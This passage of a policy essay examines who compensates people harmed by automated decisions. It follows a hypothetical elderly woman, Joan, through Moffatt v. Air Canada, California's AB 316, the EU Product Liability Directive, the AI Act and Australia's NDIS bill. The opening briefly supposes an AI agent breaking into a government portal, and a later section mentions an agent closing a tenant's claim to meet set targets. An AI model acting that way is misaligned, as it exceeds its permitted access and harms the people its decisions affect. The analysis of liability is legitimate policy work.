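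This protection does not extend to accidents or crimes. When an aircraft crashes, a separate public body with legal power to obtain the evidence investigates and publishes its findings. If AI agents were treated the same way, an agent's failed attempt to enter a government portal could stay confidential. If the agent got in, the developer would have to tell the portal's owner at once, and an outside investigator would publish a report.

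The comparison with pilots is weaker on motives. A pilot who doesn't report a dangerous runway may have to land on it again next week, while nobody at OpenAI was at risk from a breach of Medicare. AI companies therefore probably need a stronger duty to report than pilots do.

Confidential reporting could also help their employees. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among ten gaps to fill. With a channel like NASA's, an engineer who read the internal record on 12 August and thought her employer was taking too long could have reported it that afternoon without risking her job.

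## Who pays under the law

An incident report can lead to repairs, but it doesn't compensate anyone. Whether a person gets money for a bad automated decision depends on where she lives, whom she can sue and, above all, what kind of loss she suffered.

Suppose Joan, who is 82 and lives alone, needs one level of home-care funding and a program puts her on the level below. Based on the average gap between levels in Australia's scheme, she loses about A$185 of care a week. Her daughter gives up a day's work each week to help, and Joan pays a cleaner from her savings. One morning, when nobody is there to help her shower, she falls and breaks her hip.

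Lawyers treat these harms very differently. Joan's hip injury counts as personal injury. The missing funding is a purely financial loss, meaning one that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Because Joan is hypothetical, this section can consider the same harms under the law in Canada, California, the European Union and Australia.

### Blaming the machine

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow retroactive claims. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in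 damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the argument remarkable and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's summary, though many accounts attribute it to the airline, including a BBC article that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reprints. The airline's argument would have been just as weak if an employee had given the wrong answer.

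Moffatt lost only money and still won, because the law on negligent misrepresentation covers careless false statements that somebody reasonably relies on. Joan's complaint is about a decision a program made, not a false statement she relied on. She would be closer to Moffatt's position if the department's chatbot had told her she had 90 days to appeal when she had only 28, and she had missed the deadline. Even then, Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and a government department could say it has no such relationship with her. Courts also don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal.

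California has written a similar principle into statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

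The law changes less than it seems to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with this defence. Plaintiffs must still prove their case, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much others were at fault. Business groups had worried that the bill might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and late amendments clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

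If an agent had closed Joan's file, its developer couldn't argue that the agent had acted alone. The developer could argue that the department had given the agent out-of-date records, or that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. The second argument brings back much of Matthias's responsibility gap as a question of foreseeability, but it should fail for something as predictable as a wrongful refusal.

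AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't give Joan a claim, which is her larger problem. California courts generally don't award damages for negligence that causes purely financial loss, and she can sue a public agency only where a statute allows it. She might have a case over the hip if she could prove that someone was careless.

### Software as a defective product

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer will have to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took every reasonable care, so claimants will not have to prove carelessness. The directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

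A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what its intended users need and whether it can keep learning after release. Because the test is about safety, a program that does its job badly but endangers nobody isn't defective.

The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This seems to apply to Matthias's self-adjusting lift, but the stranded executive lost only business, which the directive doesn't cover. Manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover, although countries can remove this defence for certain products.

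The directive helps claimants prove their case, mainly because the developer usually has the evidence. Joan would first have to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and, if this took only reasonable effort, to present it in a form she could understand. If the developer refused, the court would presume the product was defective. It would also presume this if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

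Some cases are too technical for a claimant to prove even with the documents. If Joan's were one, she would need to show only that a defect, or its link to her fall, was likely, and the court would presume the rest. She wouldn't have to explain how the AI worked. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions. Rivers used a simpler version of this idea in *Moffatt* when he accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare because Air Canada had produced no evidence of what it would have been.

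None of this would help Joan recover the missing funding. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely for business, and the loss of personal data. Compensation for these harms includes the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. A system for rationing public services is most likely to cause purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, and according to the preamble, none of these leads to liability by itself.

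Her hip injury is covered, but her claim would still be difficult. The developer would say that a funding calculator isn't a safety device, and that the department, the care provider and a wet floor all came between the program and the fall. If the government had written the faulty formula into a regulation, the developer could also defend itself on the ground that the defect resulted from complying with the law.

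The directive mostly doesn't cover the department. It makes manufacturers liable and, in some cases, importers and sellers, and a department that only uses a program is none of these. A department can count as a manufacturer if it builds a program for its own use or changes one so much that the risks change. The directive also applies only to commercial activity. Its preamble counts making products for publicly funded services as commercial, but a court might still have to decide whether a ministry's own software qualifies.

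Each EU country must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If Joan's country missed the deadline, she couldn't normally enforce the directive against a private developer, though judges would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. A program the department bought in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules unless an update or the system's own learning later changes it substantially.

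### The directive that Europe dropped

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, including those against deployers. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof when an AI system caused damage. The European Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to the legal information service Lexis+.

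Its loss matters most to people complaining about how an organisation used a system that worked as designed. Suppose the department had bought a sound program and then set it to reject any file with a missing document. The developer would not have sold a defective product, so Joan would have to prove the department's fault under national law, and her access to the program's records would depend on her country's courts.

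The dropped directive would have helped people prove existing claims, but it wouldn't have created a new right to compensation. Joan would still have had no claim in a country whose courts don't award damages for purely financial loss.

### Reasons, review and appeal

Joan's best chance of getting the right funding is through public law, which governs how the state makes decisions. She can ask for reasons, then for an internal review by another official. After that, many countries let her go to a tribunal that can decide the case from scratch and replace the department's decision. A court usually examines only whether the decision was lawful. If it wasn't, the court normally sends it back for the department to decide again.

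A wrong funding level may be lawful. If the program applied the official formula correctly to accurate answers, the fault is in the formula, and a court may have no ground to intervene. A tribunal can do more, but it generally has only the powers of the official whose decision it reviews. Where the law binds that official to the software's result, as in Australian aged care, the tribunal may be able to correct little more than the answers entered into the software.

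Joan bears the cost while she waits. A 90-day review costs her about A$2,400 in care. Even if the department backdates the money, her daughter doesn't get her lost wages back. The appeal won't compensate Joan for her hip either.

In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies that use AI to decide on essential benefits and services to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harm those groups could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how to complain. They must also report the results to the market regulator. The Act encourages them to involve affected people in the assessment but doesn't require it.

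Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system significantly affects her and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Joan might learn that the program had rated her as able to wash without help. That would be useful in an appeal, but neither article entitles her to money or a different result.

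She will have to wait for these rights. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay covers Article 27. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so people probably can't rely on it any sooner.

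Even then, a program like Australia's might fall outside both articles, because the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Joan would have to rely instead on data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

### Australia's disability bill

Australia may soon let software make more decisions of the kind that went wrong for Joan. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A bill to amend the scheme reached Parliament on 14 May 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The bill would allow the scheme's chief executive to arrange for computer programs to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements.

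Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, contrast this with a benefit that goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A computer can check that list at least as well as a clerk can, but no list shows how much help someone needs to live alone, and two careful people may disagree about it. Brennan, Sacher and Santow know of no earlier Australian law that expressly lets software decide questions like how much help someone needs. They also object that the bill, as introduced, restricted people's rights to a review.

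The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the change more modestly, saying that computers would handle "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". These are among the least controversial uses of a much wider power. UTS (2026), the university where Brennan and colleagues work, points out that the bill would also allow automatic decisions about a person's support needs and access to funding.

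Amendments in July added an independent review of the law in 2029 and a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week's notice on a website is unlikely to reach many of the people concerned. The changes proposed in the Senate in August are more useful. Under the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), a request for reassessment would count as refused if the agency hadn't answered it within 90 days, and the person could then seek a review. The agency would also have to explain any debt it claims and give the person 28 days to respond, which would have helped Robodebt's victims. Neither the summary of the July amendments nor that of the August changes mentions a ban on automating evaluative judgements.

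New Zealand has been more cautious. According to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), a welfare law that parliament passed in May 2026 expands automation only for straightforward decisions that need no discretion. That expansion wouldn't cover Joan's assessment.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, although the Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. Brennan and colleagues report that by 2024 Parliament had passed 46 provisions that let computers make decisions, many without safeguards. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation, which ended in January 2025, on a common framework. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead the work (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The government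 had proposed its boldest use of automation, in the disability bill, two months earlier, before writing the rules for it. Kate Chaney MP has proposed her own bill, and disability groups are asking for a right to human review (The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*).

An Australian government department can compensate someone who has lost money through defective administration, but it has no legal duty to do so. The Senate has passed an online safety law that lets people sue digital services for damages, including some that use AI, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). An official formula for care funding is unlikely to count as such a service, so Australians may find it easier to get damages from a chatbot company than from a department that underfunded their care.

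| Route | Missing care funding | Broken hip | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim like Moffatt's | Only if she relied on a false statement | Unlikely | The organisation that runs the chatbot |
| Negligence claim in California | Usually not | Possibly, if she proves fault | Developer, deployer or both |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Possibly, without proving fault | Usually the developer |
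| Review or appeal | Yes, if the reviewer can change the level | No | The department |
| Australia's discretionary payments | If the department agrees | If the department agrees | The department |

### Developers, deployers or an insurance fund

There is a good case for making developers pay, because they know the most about the system and one repair can protect every customer's clients. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that the risk of liability gives companies a financial reason to test and monitor their products. The EU directive goes further and imposes liability without fault, on the grounds that this shares the risks of modern technology fairly.

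The objection to making developers pay is that they often don't make the choice that causes the harm. The city, for example, set the targets that led its agent to close the tenant's claim. If the developer had to pay for every customer's bad targets, it would raise its prices or refuse to sell to welfare offices. Volunteers who write software for charities might stop.

Making deployers pay puts the cost on the organisation that chose the system, set its goal and decided how much to check. Joan also knows who the deployer is, because its name is on the letter, whereas she may never learn who wrote the program. But a small charity can't inspect a large company's model, and one serious claim could close it. A government department can afford to pay, but it would be using taxpayers' money. If the compensation comes out of the care budget, there is less money for other people on the waiting list,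 while the officials who chose the system lose nothing.

Sharing the liability would let Joan get money before this is decided. Under joint and several liability, she could claim the full amount from either party and leave them to argue about who owes what. The EU directive already works this way when several companies are liable for the same damage. But the richer party may pay for everything even if it did little wrong. A large developer can also undo the sharing by contract, making a city agree to cover the developer's losses as a condition of sale.

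Insurance would spread the cost more widely. Suppose a scheme assesses 100,000 people a year, puts 2% of them one level too low and takes six months to correct each mistake. At Australia's average gap between levels, those 2,000 people would lose about A$9.6 million in total, so a levy of A$96 per assessment would cover the loss. Nobody would have to prove fault, and people like Joan could get their money without a lawyer.

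Setting the levy requires knowing the error rate, which no one has established for the aged-care tool. Errors can be measured, at least for simpler payments. Brennan and colleagues report that Australia's auditors estimated the system for calculating pensions had underpaid people by A$1.33 billion over three years. A harder problem is that software makes the same mistake everywhere at once. If a faulty update put 30% of people on the wrong level, the fund would need A$144 million, 15 times what it had collected. A flat levy would also give a department little reason to reduce errors, so the levy should rise with the number that independent audits find.

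For benefits and care, the deployer should probably pay first. It can restore the funding and compensate for the delay, then recover the money from the developer if the software was at fault. The department has the records to bring such a claim and the developer has the expertise to defend it, while Joan has neither the records nor the expertise.

The government could also pay at the higher level until it decides a review, so that people don't lose money while they wait. If all 800 or so Australians who asked for an aged-care review had received an average increase for 13 weeks, it would have cost about A$1.9 million. More people would ask for reviews if they were paid the higher level in the meantime, and some of them would be wrong. But even ten times as many requests would have cost less than 2% of the A$1.4 billion that, according to one MP, the government underspent on home care last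 year. The department could let people who lose their review keep the money, since demanding it back from an 82-year-old woman would lose more goodwill than the money was worth.
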